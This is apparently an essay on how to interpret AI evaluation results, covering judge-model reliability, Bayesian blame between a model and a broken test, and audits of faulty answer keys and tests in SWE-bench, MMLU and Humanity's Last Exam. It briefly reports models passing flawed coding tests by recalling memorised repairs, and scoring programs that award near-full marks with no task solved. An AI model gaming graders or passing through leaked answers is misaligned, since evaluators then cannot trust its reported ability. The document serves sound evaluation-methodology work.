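When the judge marks an individual answer as harmful, that mark is evidence of harm whichever version of the judge the evaluator used. The strict judge is 4.75 times as likely to mark a harmful answer this way as a harmless one, and the lenient judge is 12 times as likely. In general, the evaluator need only assume that the judge is more likely to mark an answer as harmful if it is harmful than if it is harmless. This is the same as assuming that the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. They add up to 175% for the strict judge, 155% for the lenient one, and exactly 100% for a coin toss.

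The company's claim, however, is about the rate of harm, and whether the 15 marks support it depends on which judge the evaluator used. Assuming the answers are independent, 15 marks from a lenient judge favour a rival estimate of 18% over the company's 2% by about 150 to 1. The same number from a strict judge favours the 2% by about 1,700 to 1, because a strict judge would mark about 20 answers in 100 even if the chatbot never gave a harmful one. So the evaluator can count each mark as evidence against the answer concerned and still not know whether the total is evidence for or against the company's claim.

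Even the weak assumption needs support. Suppose the program that reads the judge's replies may have swapped the two labels. If the judge is otherwise accurate, a "harmful" mark is about as likely for a harmless answer with swapped labels as for a harmful answer with correct labels, so the mark is not evidence for one over the other. Sober accepts that Duhem and Quine are right about cases with this structure. His own example is a demon who makes printed pages look like salamis and salamis look like printed pages. He thinks such cases are rare in science. Swapped labels are an ordinary programming error, but testing the judge on a few obviously harmful and obviously harmless answers would expose them.

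The tuberculosis example depends on both companies having tried their kits on people whose condition they already knew, and nobody has tested the judge this way. Galileo also tried his telescope on things he could check by other means, such as ships' flags and distant inscriptions, before he used it to argue that Jupiter has moons. Sober adds that people could still wonder whether a telescope that worked over a few miles would work at such a distance. The same worry applies to a judge tested on short chat replies and then used on long technical documents.

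In *Evidence and Evolution* (2008), Sober says explicitly that the background assumptions in a test must be justified without relying on the hypotheses being tested or on the result that is supposed to decide between them. So the evaluator cannot argue that the judge is sound because it found the harmful answers she expected, and the company cannot argue that the judge is unsound because its chatbot is safe.

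Roush (2005), in *Testability and Candor*, examines theories whose truth bears on the reliability of their own tests. Popper had accused psychoanalysis of protecting itself from refutation in this way, because analysts can interpret a patient's rejection of the analysis as resistance, which the theory predicts. A similar problem arises if a company claims that its model can recognise harmful text and then uses that model to judge its own answers. If the claim is false, the test is likely to miss the failures that would show it. Roush thinks we should be suspicious of such tests by default, but that independent evidence about the test can remove the problem. Human labels for a sample of the answers might provide that evidence.

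Before any check, Sober's account leaves the evaluator with conditional conclusions. She can say what the 15 marks would show if the judge's error rates were those of the strict version, or of the lenient one. She can't say what they show if the judge is merely "unsound", because a judge can be unsound in countless ways, and each gives the result a different probability. (Assigning probabilities to these possibilities is another option, and it replaces acceptance with degrees of confidence.)

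### Does trust need a justification first?

Sober wants support for the test before relying on its result. Crispin Wright and James Pryor disagree about whether every source of evidence needs such support. Their dispute began with a short argument by the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who held up a hand, said "Here is a hand", and inferred that there is a material world. Most philosophers feel something is wrong with this proof, but they disagree about what.

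Wright holds that an experience of a hand can justify the belief that there is a hand only if one already has independent justification for accepting that there is a material world. The argument from the hand to the material world therefore cannot provide that justification. This position is called conservatism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) illustrates the pattern with Wright's example of the twins Jessica and Jocelyn, who look exactly alike. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica and conclude that she is Jessica, and therefore not Jocelyn. But her looks support the first conclusion only if you already have a reason to think she is not Jocelyn. You could identify her from her passport without any such reason.

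Pryor's position, called dogmatism, is that an experience of a hand gives you immediate justification for believing that there is a hand. You need no prior justification for thinking that you are not dreaming or being deceived. The name is misleading, because he allows that perceptual justification can always be overturned. You lose it if you acquire evidence that you are being deceived, or that deception is as likely as not.

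If conservatism applies to the judge, the evaluator should not conclude that any answer is harmful until she has a justification for accepting the judge. If Pryor's view of perception extends to graders, she can conclude at once that the 15 marked answers are harmful, as long as she has no reason to doubt the judge.

The best argument for Pryor is that Wright's demand seems to lead to scepticism. We learn how well our eyes work largely by using them. If we needed an independent justification for trusting perception before it could justify anything, we might never get one. Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, recognises the danger and compares it to Hume's problem about induction, where we seem able to defend reasoning from past to future only by reasoning that way. He replies that conservatism does not lead to scepticism if we may rationally rely on presuppositions such as the reliability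 of perception without first gathering evidence for them.

Wright calls this permission an entitlement to accept something without evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Transmission of Justification and Warrant*, acceptance for Wright includes believing something, taking it for granted, or acting on the assumption that it is true. So his requirement is weaker than it first appears, because a person can meet it for the existence of a material world without having done anything.

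But the evaluator probably can't claim an entitlement of this kind for the judge. Wright uses it for cornerstones, which are propositions that one must have independent justification for accepting if any claim in a whole area is to be justified. The soundness of one judge model is not a cornerstone for claims about harmful answers, because a toxicologist can assess the answer about household cleaners without the judge. On Wright's view, the evaluator would need ordinary evidence to justify trusting the judge.

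Roger White also gives a strong argument for Wright's side, using probability. Let S be the possibility that an answer is harmless and the judge wrongly marks it as harmful. If S is true, the judge is certain to return "harmful", so that verdict cannot be evidence against S and must in fact make S more probable. Suppose that, before seeing the verdict, the evaluator gives S a 5% chance and a "harmful" mark a 20% chance overall. After she sees the mark, the probability of S is 5/20, or 25%. She is now 75% confident that the answer is harmful, but only because she already thought this kind of error unlikely before she saw the verdict. Dogmatism appears to let her infer from the mark that the answer is harmful, and from this that the judge has not made the mistake in S. If she repeated this for every mark, she could conclude that the judge had a perfect record without anyone having checked an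 answer, which is obviously circular.

Dogmatists can reply that the calculation requires the error to be improbable beforehand, but the evaluator doesn't need a justification for thinking so. Pryor also thinks that Moore's proof justifies its conclusion but can't persuade someone who already doubts that there is a material world, because that person has to distrust the experience the proof relies on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* describes this as the difference between justifying a conclusion and resolving doubt about it. If the same holds for graders, a company with no doubts about its judge may be justified in relying on the verdicts, but more verdicts from that judge can't persuade a regulator who doubts it.

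The first reply is more convincing for eyesight than for a new judge model. Most people would agree that we may treat constant hallucination as improbable without an argument, but it is much harder to see why we may do the same for errors by an untested program.

Extending Pryor's view to graders raises a further difficulty. He claims that experiences justify belief in what they present to us. When the evaluator looks at her screen, she sees the word "harmful". This may give her immediate justification for believing that the judge returned that verdict, but she has to infer that the answer is harmful. In a comparable case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a boiling kettle justifies the belief that the liquid inside is at about 100°C only if one knows that the liquid is water and that the air pressure is that of sea level. Someone could accept Pryor's whole view of perception and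 still require such background knowledge for kettles and judge models.

Annalisa Coliva takes a position between Pryor's and Wright's. She agrees with Wright that we have to assume cornerstones, and with Pryor that we need no justification for them. On her view, the assumption is unjustified but permitted. Applied to a grader, this would come close to Cohen's notion of acceptance, since the evaluator would assume that the judge is sound and reason from there. But Coliva permits unjustified assumptions because nobody could justify the cornerstones, and that reason does not apply to an evaluator who could have the judge checked quickly.

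Wright and Pryor agree that positive reasons for doubt can defeat a justification, which reduces the practical difference between them. Evaluators already have reasons to doubt judge models. In Zhang's experiment, rewording the judge's instructions nearly tripled the share of one model's responses that the judge marked as harmful. An evaluator who knows this has grounds to doubt that 15 marks in 100 reflect the chatbot's true rate, unless she has some evidence about how strictly her own judge applies its definition. Without that evidence, she can no longer take the rate on trust, even on Pryor's view. She need not doubt every verdict, though. If one of the 15 answers gives complete instructions for poisoning someone, she can read it and see that it is harmful, and her conclusion about that answer then no longer depends on the judge.

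## When a result is surprising, should one doubt the model or the grader?

A coding model has repaired hundreds of similar bugs, but its repair of one more fails the test. The model may have been unable to do this task, or the test may be broken. Duhem's argument leaves both possibilities open, but an evaluator who can say how confident she was in each beforehand can treat that confidence as a probability and revise it after seeing the result. Philosophers call this approach Bayesian, after Bayes's theorem, the rule for making the revision.

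### What one fail shows

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a sound test passes a model exactly when the model can do the task, and that a broken test fails every solution. Before the verdict, the evaluator puts the chance that the model can do the task at 0.90 and the chance that the test is broken at 0.15. She also assumes that the two are independent. In 1,000 cases like this one, she should expect these results:

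| | Sound test | Broken test |
|---|---|---|
| Model can do the task | 765 passes | 135 fails |
| Model cannot do the task | 85 fails | 15 fails |

The model can do the task in 135 of the 235 failures, so after a failure her confidence that it can should drop from 0.90 to 135/235, or about 0.57. The test is broken in 150 of the failures, so the probability that it is broken should rise from 0.15 to 150/235, or about 0.64.

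The fail is therefore evidence against the model, even though the evaluator was never certain about the test and now thinks it is probably broken. A model that can't do the task is certain to fail, while a model that can do it has only a 15% chance of failing. If she already knew the test was broken, a fail would be certain either way, so she would learn nothing about the model.

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) treats an unreliable instrument as a randomiser, which gives a positive report equally often whether or not the thing it should detect is there. A test that fails everything is the extreme case, with no chance of a positive report. But if there is some chance that the instrument is reliable, a positive report still gives the hypothesis some support.

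The numbers also depend on how tests break. If broken tests passed half of all solutions at random, a broken test would be a poorer explanation of the fail, so the same fail would lower the evaluator's confidence in the model to 0.42 and raise the probability of a broken test only to 0.47.

### Strong models and broken tests

Now suppose a much weaker model, with only a 0.30 chance of being able to do the task, takes the same test and fails. In 1,000 such attempts there would be 745 fails. The model could do the task in 45 of them, and the test would be broken in 150. After the fail, the evaluator should put the chance that the model can do the task at 0.06 and the chance that the test is broken at 0.20. There are as many broken tests as before, but the weak model's own failures far outnumber them. An evaluator looking for broken tests will therefore find more per hour by reading the failures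 of strong models than those of weak ones.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined parts of 15 older benchmarks on which leading models scored close to the maximum. On most of these benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions.

But some of the surprising failures were real. In one question, somebody regrets stirring coffee with a pen because "it got full of ink", and the model has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the coffee, but most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested in early 2025 answered incorrectly. An evaluator who assumed that capable models do not fail such easy questions would have wrongly discarded this question.

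If two strong models, each with a 0.90 chance of being able to do the task, both fail it, the probability of a broken test rises to about 0.95, assuming the models' abilities are independent. But models often make the same mistakes. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports a problem about effective gravity on which 27 runs returned the same wrong value. A majority vote would have replaced the correct answer with this shared error. On another problem, the wrong answers spanned more than 40 orders of magnitude and the passes came from the strongest configurations, which is what one would expect if the task is hard and the answer key is right.

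*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of the differences between models. Models with high overall scores should tend to do better on each question. If weaker models pass a question and stronger ones fail it, experts examine it. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions that the method flagged had evident faults. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, so it may also flag a good question that needs a different skill. If a test fails every model, there is no correlation to calculate, so this statistic alone would not find the broken test in the example.

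### When the blame falls almost entirely on one side

The philosopher Jon Dorling gave the best-known Bayesian answer to Duhem's problem in 1979 and restated it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). His example is a small, long-term acceleration of the Moon. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained it, and astronomers celebrated. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which meant that the observations conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

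Dorling argues that this was rational. He supposes that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. After the conflict, the theory drops only to 0.897, while by his formula the assumption drops to about 0.003. The reason is that nearly all the serious rivals to Newton's theory failed to explain the speeding-up as well. Dorling gives only about 2% of the rivals' combined probability to theories that would have predicted it. He writes this in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

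new odds on the theory = old odds on the theory / (1 + k × old odds on the assumption)

Here k is the share of the rivals, weighted by probability, that explain the result without giving up the assumption. For the Moon, k is 0.02. In the coding example, the theory is that the model can do the task, and the assumption is that the test is sound. The only rival is that the model cannot do the task, which fully explains a fail, so k is 1. The odds that the model can do the task drop from 9 to 9 / (1 + 0.85/0.15), or 1.35, which again gives a probability of 0.57. Dorling notes that theories in the social sciences are usually in this weaker position, because plausible rivals can easily explain a failed prediction.

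Evaluators sometimes get results that resemble the Moon's. Suppose the log shows a fail one second after the start, before any model could have written a repair. Suppose also that broken tests always produce this record, while sound tests produce it for only 2% of the tasks the model cannot do and never for tasks it can do. Then k is 0.02. Confidence in the model falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, while the probability that the test is broken rises to 0.99. An evaluator should therefore consider both how probable each explanation was beforehand and how well it accounts for the details of the fail.

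Michael Strevens proposed a simpler calculation in 2001. It uses the failed prediction only to rule out that the theory and the assumption are both true. If the two are independent, whichever was less probable at the start loses the larger share of its probability. This gives the right answer in the original coding example, because the fail shows only that the model did not have both the ability and a sound test. For the one-second fail, it would still give 0.57 instead of 0.89, because it ignores the timing. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is far stronger than it looks, and *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two accounts, favours Dorling's. In one of Dorling's variations, the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, yet the assumption drops to 0.067 and the theory only to 0.56.

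### Are the starting probabilities arbitrary?

An obvious objection is that the evaluator made up the 0.90 and the 0.15, and could have reached a different conclusion with different numbers. The table gives the probability that the test is broken after a fail, for other starting points:

| Chance of a broken test beforehand | Weak model (0.30) | Middling model (0.60) | Strong model (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
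| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

In every case, a fail raises the probability that the test is broken, more so for a stronger model, and lowers confidence in the model. But the explanation the evaluator should favour depends on how probable a broken test was to begin with. A broken test is the likelier explanation only if that starting probability was above about 9% for the strong model, or about 41% for the weak one. Confidence in the strong model after a fail ranges from 0.31 in the top row to 0.73 in the bottom row. The objection is therefore right about how much she should doubt the model, but not about the direction in which the fail should shift her beliefs.

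The answer also depends on whether the model's ability and the test's soundness are independent. Bovens and Hartmann criticise earlier Bayesians for assuming independence, since a hypothesis and the theory behind an instrument are often closely connected. Similarly, tasks that are hard for models may also be hard to write tests for. If the overall figures stay at 0.90 and 0.15, but half of the tests are broken among the tasks that the model cannot do, then after a fail, confidence in the model drops to 0.50 instead of 0.57, and the probability of a broken test rises to 0.75 instead of 0.64.

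The evaluator can partly check her estimates against the results. If the model can do 90% of the tasks and 15% of the tests are broken, she expects 235 fails in 1,000 tasks. If she sees 500, she can't keep both estimates and still attribute most of the fails to broken tests. Perhaps the model can do only 59% of the tasks, or perhaps 44% of the tests are broken. Either would produce about 500 fails, so someone has to look at the tests to find out which is true.

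In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo argues that the Bayesian reconstruction does not settle which hypothesis deserves the blame, and that scientists regularly find out by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. Hartmann (2024) recalls her nickname for the Bayesian solution, "Dorling's Homework Problem". Mayo's advice is clearly good in the coding example. If the evaluator reads the test and finds it broken, her confidence in the model returns to 0.90, and if she finds it sound, her confidence drops to zero. Either result is much more useful than 0.57. The calculation is still useful when she has 500 fails and time to inspect only 50, because it indicates where she is most likely to find a fault.

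### Checking only the unwelcome results

A company that wants its model to do well will be inclined to check the failures and leave the passes alone. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists regard protecting a belief by blaming auxiliary assumptions as a common flaw in human reasoning, though the same approach led astronomers to discover Neptune. The company can also defend its practice with the Bayesian calculation, since a strong model's failures are a good place to look for broken tests. But even if each correction is right, the final score may still be wrong, because answers that were wrongly passed go unchecked.

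This happens because some broken tests pass every solution. Suppose that 1,700 of 2,000 tasks have sound tests, 150 have tests that fail every solution and 150 have tests that pass every solution. Suppose also that a reviewer who examines a verdict always notices a broken test and corrects the verdict.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can do | 1,800 (90%) | 600 (30%) |
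| Passes before any check | 1,680 (84%) | 660 (33%) |
| Passes after checking only the fails | 1,815 (91%) | 705 (35%) |
| Passes after checking everything | 1,800 (90%) | 600 (30%) |

Checking only the fails brings the strong model's score much closer to the truth but moves the weak model's score further from it, because the reviewer restores 45 passes that the weak model deserved but leaves in place 105 that it did not. Checking only one model's fails can also distort a comparison between two equally strong models. Even if every correction is honest, when the company has reviewers check its own model's fails but not a competitor's, its model will score 91% and the competitor's 84%.

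Researchers with nothing to sell also start from failures, because it saves time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-examined the answer keys of statistics exams only for questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and corrected two keys. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified by concentrating on tasks that its own model often failed. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts each apparent error into a mistake by the model, a mistake by the grader, or a fault in the question or its reference solution. These categories are useful, but they leave out wrong answers that were marked correct. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one model failed. They acknowledge that their count of faulty questions is only a lower bound, since they would miss any question on which all the models agreed with a faulty key.

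Wrong passes can be more common than wrong fails. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic graders with human labels on 2,160 recorded attempts by AI agents. Judge models at the level of GPT-4.1 were biased mainly towards passing attempts that should have failed, whichever prompt they received. An evaluator who checked only the attempts those judges failed would have missed most of their errors.

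Bovens and Hartmann show that a second favourable report from the same doubtful instrument sometimes lowers confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be good at hard proofs, solving 30% of them, or poor, solving 10%. She gives her judge model a 50% chance of being reliable, and if it is unreliable it passes 90% of proofs regardless of quality. One pass raises her confidence that the model is good from 0.50 to about 0.55. A pass on a second, different proof lowers it to about 0.52, because two passes on problems this hard make it more likely that the judge is lenient.

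### Checks that do not follow the evaluator's wishes

The simplest remedy is to check passes as well as fails. If the evaluator can't check everything, she can draw a random sample of each to estimate how often the grader errs, then spend any remaining time on surprising verdicts, including a weak model's passes and a strong model's fails. In the table above, tests that pass everything account for 23% of the weak model's passes and 9% of the strong model's.

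An evaluator can also judge the tests without starting from any model's result. The rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers whether a competent developer who had read only the task description could reliably write a solution that passes. It also covers whether the tests are so narrow that they fail correct solutions or so broad that they pass incorrect ones.

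Preregistration, which means recording the plan before seeing the results, removes another opportunity for favouritism. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that AI experiments offer a vast number of combinations of model, prompt and settings, and that trying another costs almost nothing. Researchers can search, deliberately or not, until they get the result they want. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, the researchers fixed the dataset, grader, scoring rules and stopping criteria beforehand, limited how often they could modify the system, and kept every failed attempt. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, asks for a publicly verifiable plan that includes the criteria for excluding tasks.

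Such a plan can still allow evaluators to fix a broken test. They can decide beforehand what will count as broken, and commit to regrading every model after a fix and publishing the scores from before and after. Readers can then see how much the corrections changed the scores and which models they helped.

The last precaution is to hide the model's identity from the person who reviews the verdict, as METR did when maintainers reviewed patches. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* combined blind labelling with a guideline fixed in advance, a history of changes to it, and a record of the original labels beside the final ones. A strong model's fail is better evidence of a broken test than a weak model's, so the evaluator can use the model's identity to choose which tests to inspect while keeping it from the reviewer who inspects them. A reviewer who knows that the fail came from a strong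 model may call a doubtful test broken for that reason alone. If the evaluator then combines his finding with her own estimate of 0.64, she counts the model's reputation twice.

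## How often are answer keys and software tests wrong?

Published error rates for benchmarks range from about 1% to nearly 90%. Much of that range comes from which items auditors examine, because tasks that strong models fail are more likely to have faulty graders. The rates also differ because some auditors count only wrong answers in the key, while others also count questions too vague to have one right answer.

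*Pervasive label errors in test sets destabilize machine learning benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. A program flagged suspicious labels, and people then confirmed that about half of those were wrong. The estimate is a minimum because nobody checked the labels the program didn't flag. Most later audits have the same limitation.

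### Coding tasks that a strong model kept failing

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 Python repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's model o3 had not solved these 138 tasks consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks were faulty.

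That is 82 tasks. If the 362 unreviewed tasks are all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. The true share may be higher, but it is unlikely to be near 59%. Because o3 consistently passed the other tasks, their tests can't be rejecting every correct solution. The tests might still accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures would not reveal.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require a detail of the code that the task description leaves out. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program's classes. The task is to make the diagrams show the types that programmers have written beside their variables. The developer who originally fixed this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the project's tests import that function by name, but the task description doesn't include the name. A model can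 therefore write a repair that draws the diagrams correctly and still fail, because Python stops with an error when the test file imports a function that doesn't exist.

In another 26 tasks, the tests check for things the description doesn't ask for. For example, a developer of sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one change. The tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks have various other faults.

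All 82 tasks had passed an earlier check. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks to remove this kind of problem, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 that they kept.

A model that could do every task but failed these 82 would score 83.6%. In the six months before the audit, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Someone who trusted the tests might have concluded from this slow rise that the models were reaching the limit of their ability, but the best score was also close to the maximum that the tests allowed.

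Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, taken from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer can't work out an unstated name, so a model that supplies it has either guessed it or seen the answer. One pass could be a lucky guess, but 31 suggested that the answers had been in the training data.

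OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about the tasks. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem report, for at least some tasks. Over-strict tests are especially misleading here, because a model that remembers the published repair can score higher than one that solves the problem independently.

### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too lax

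The faults described so far make tests too strict, so they reject correct work, which reduces a grader's sensitivity. Tests can also be too lax and accept wrong or incomplete work, which reduces its specificity. The terms in OpenAI's February audit can be confusing because "narrow" tests, which enforce unstated details, and "wide" tests, which check unstated functions, are both too strict.

Tests that are too strict lower scores and tests that are too lax raise them, by amounts that differ between models. If one test in ten fails every solution, a model that can do 90% of the tasks loses 9 points and a model that can do 30% loses 3. If one test in ten passes every solution, the stronger model gains 1 point and the weaker model gains 7. Either fault shrinks the gap between them from 60 points to 54.

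Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* looked for both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

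Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so even the engineers' figure is a minimum by their own standard. Each engineer first judged the task independently, but could then read the automated analysis that had flagged it, which gave them some help in finding faults.

The two reviews differed most over lax tests. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in only 4.1% (about 30). Lax tests may be harder to notice than strict ones, which repeatedly fail attempts that look correct. A lax test passes an incomplete repair, and someone has to read the repair closely to see what is missing.

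A model can sometimes pass a broken task. The best model on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers judged about 180 tasks to be broken mainly for reasons other than lax tests, which leaves only 551 others. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 of those 180. It may have guessed the hidden requirement or remembered the answer, and the score doesn't distinguish these passes from ordinary successes.

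Other papers focus on lax tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways the tests in SWE-bench, the larger collection behind SWE-bench Verified, can miss a bad repair. Some tests never run the code that the repair affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. To expose the second problem, *SWE-ABS* generates plausible but wrong repairs that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to catch them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) also warns that wrong repairs often pass every test on SWE-bench, so the published scores may be too high.

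METR's study of project maintainers, described earlier, supports this warning, because some of the passing patches that the maintainers rejected did not fix the problem. Differences in sampling may explain why METR found that the tests rarely rejected valid work, despite OpenAI's 59.4% for the same benchmark. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, while most of the patches that METR's maintainers read had already passed. Neither study shows whether strict or lax tests are more common across all 500 tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports extreme cases, in which the scoring programs of six benchmarks for AI agents gave full or nearly full marks with no task solved.

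### Answer keys that every model disputes

MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 69 questions. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option from the models on the second.

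One question asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because GDP measures what a country produces, and the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The 63 wrong keys make up 91% of the disputed questions but only 1.2% of all the questions tested. Neither figure is MMLU's error rate, because the 91% covers only questions where every model opposed the key, and the 1.2% omits any wrong key that even one model agreed with. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 wrong keys among the tested questions, but the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of them, so relying on unanimity would have missed the other 51. Yue and Vance found 29 errors that the earlier review had not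 covered, which brings the total to at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the questions tested.

The earlier review, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), estimates a higher error rate, 6.49% of all MMLU questions, because it also counts unclear questions and questions with several right answers. The rate varies widely by subject. Of the virology questions examined, 57% were faulty, including 33% with a wrong key and 14% that were unclear. A model's virology score is therefore much weaker evidence of its knowledge than its overall score is.

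*From Small to Large* (2026) shows that the error rate in medical answer keys can depend strongly on which questions are checked. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, checked 612 keys without seeing how any model had answered, and a second reviewer then tried to defend each flagged key. After this defence, flags remained on 60 of the 445 questions (13%) that had divided the four leading models, and on 59 of the 94 (63%) that all 12 models had missed with at least eight choosing the same answer. Flags remained on at most six of the other 73 questions, 60 of which every model had solved.

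Dropping all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. These rates are less reliable than those from expert reviews because the auditor was a language model and may make the same mistakes as the models that missed the questions.

The main weakness of using agreement between models to find wrong answer keys is that models can make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) studied MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. When two models were both wrong according to the key, they picked the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 26% expected if their errors were unrelated. The study found 134 questions, 8.9% of the benchmark, on which the models agreed with one another but not with the key, and it calls these only candidates for correction. *Truncated Reasoning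 Under a Budget* (2026) also notes that a count of disputed questions is not a count of wrong labels, since models may share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way.

When nearly all models choose the same supposedly wrong answer, that can be good evidence that the question or its answer key is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such agreement was rare, even on the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, where the models usually did not agree on a single alternative.

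### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in dozens of subjects. Its makers accepted a question only if leading models answered it incorrectly. This rule also admits easy questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The makers paid members of the public to find mistakes. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* records that the makers removed the errors found this way before they finalised the set in April 2025.

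Later auditors still found many faults. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, used one of its agents and outside experts to compare answers with published research. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined expert reviews with repeated attempts by several models to solve each question. Two groups examined physics questions, one in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) and the other in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, whose system for sorting errors appeared earlier.

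| Audit | Questions examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 text-only biology and chemistry questions | Published research contradicts about 30% of the answers; another 20% or so are arguable |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 valid as released, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* | 98 of 202 text-only physics questions, on which GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt | 86 have a faulty question or reference answer |
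| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions, chosen by answer format and type of reasoning | 16 have a wrong or physically impossible reference answer |

The physics results are 88% and 16%, but the 88% becomes 43% of all 202 questions if the 104 that GPT-5.6 Sol passed are all sound. Much of the remaining difference may come from what the auditors counted. The 43% includes questions that omit a necessary assumption, while the 16% covers only bad reference answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* treats questions with several defensible answers separately. For example, one question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The key assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard.

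Some wrong answer keys are easy to recognise. One physics question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The reference answer is −√2, but a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction can be negative, and nor can the answer. The question writer's algebra was right until the last step. The model correctly answered 2 − √2.

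Of the 73% of questions outside the 668 valid ones, about half still had valid answers. Zhai and colleagues also checked each question's wording and worked solution, and a revision could affect any part. In mathematics and biology, most of the remaining answers were wrong, while in physics, engineering and the humanities, most were uncertain. The auditors left an answer uncertain if, for instance, experts could not agree or the question needed a non-standard assumption.

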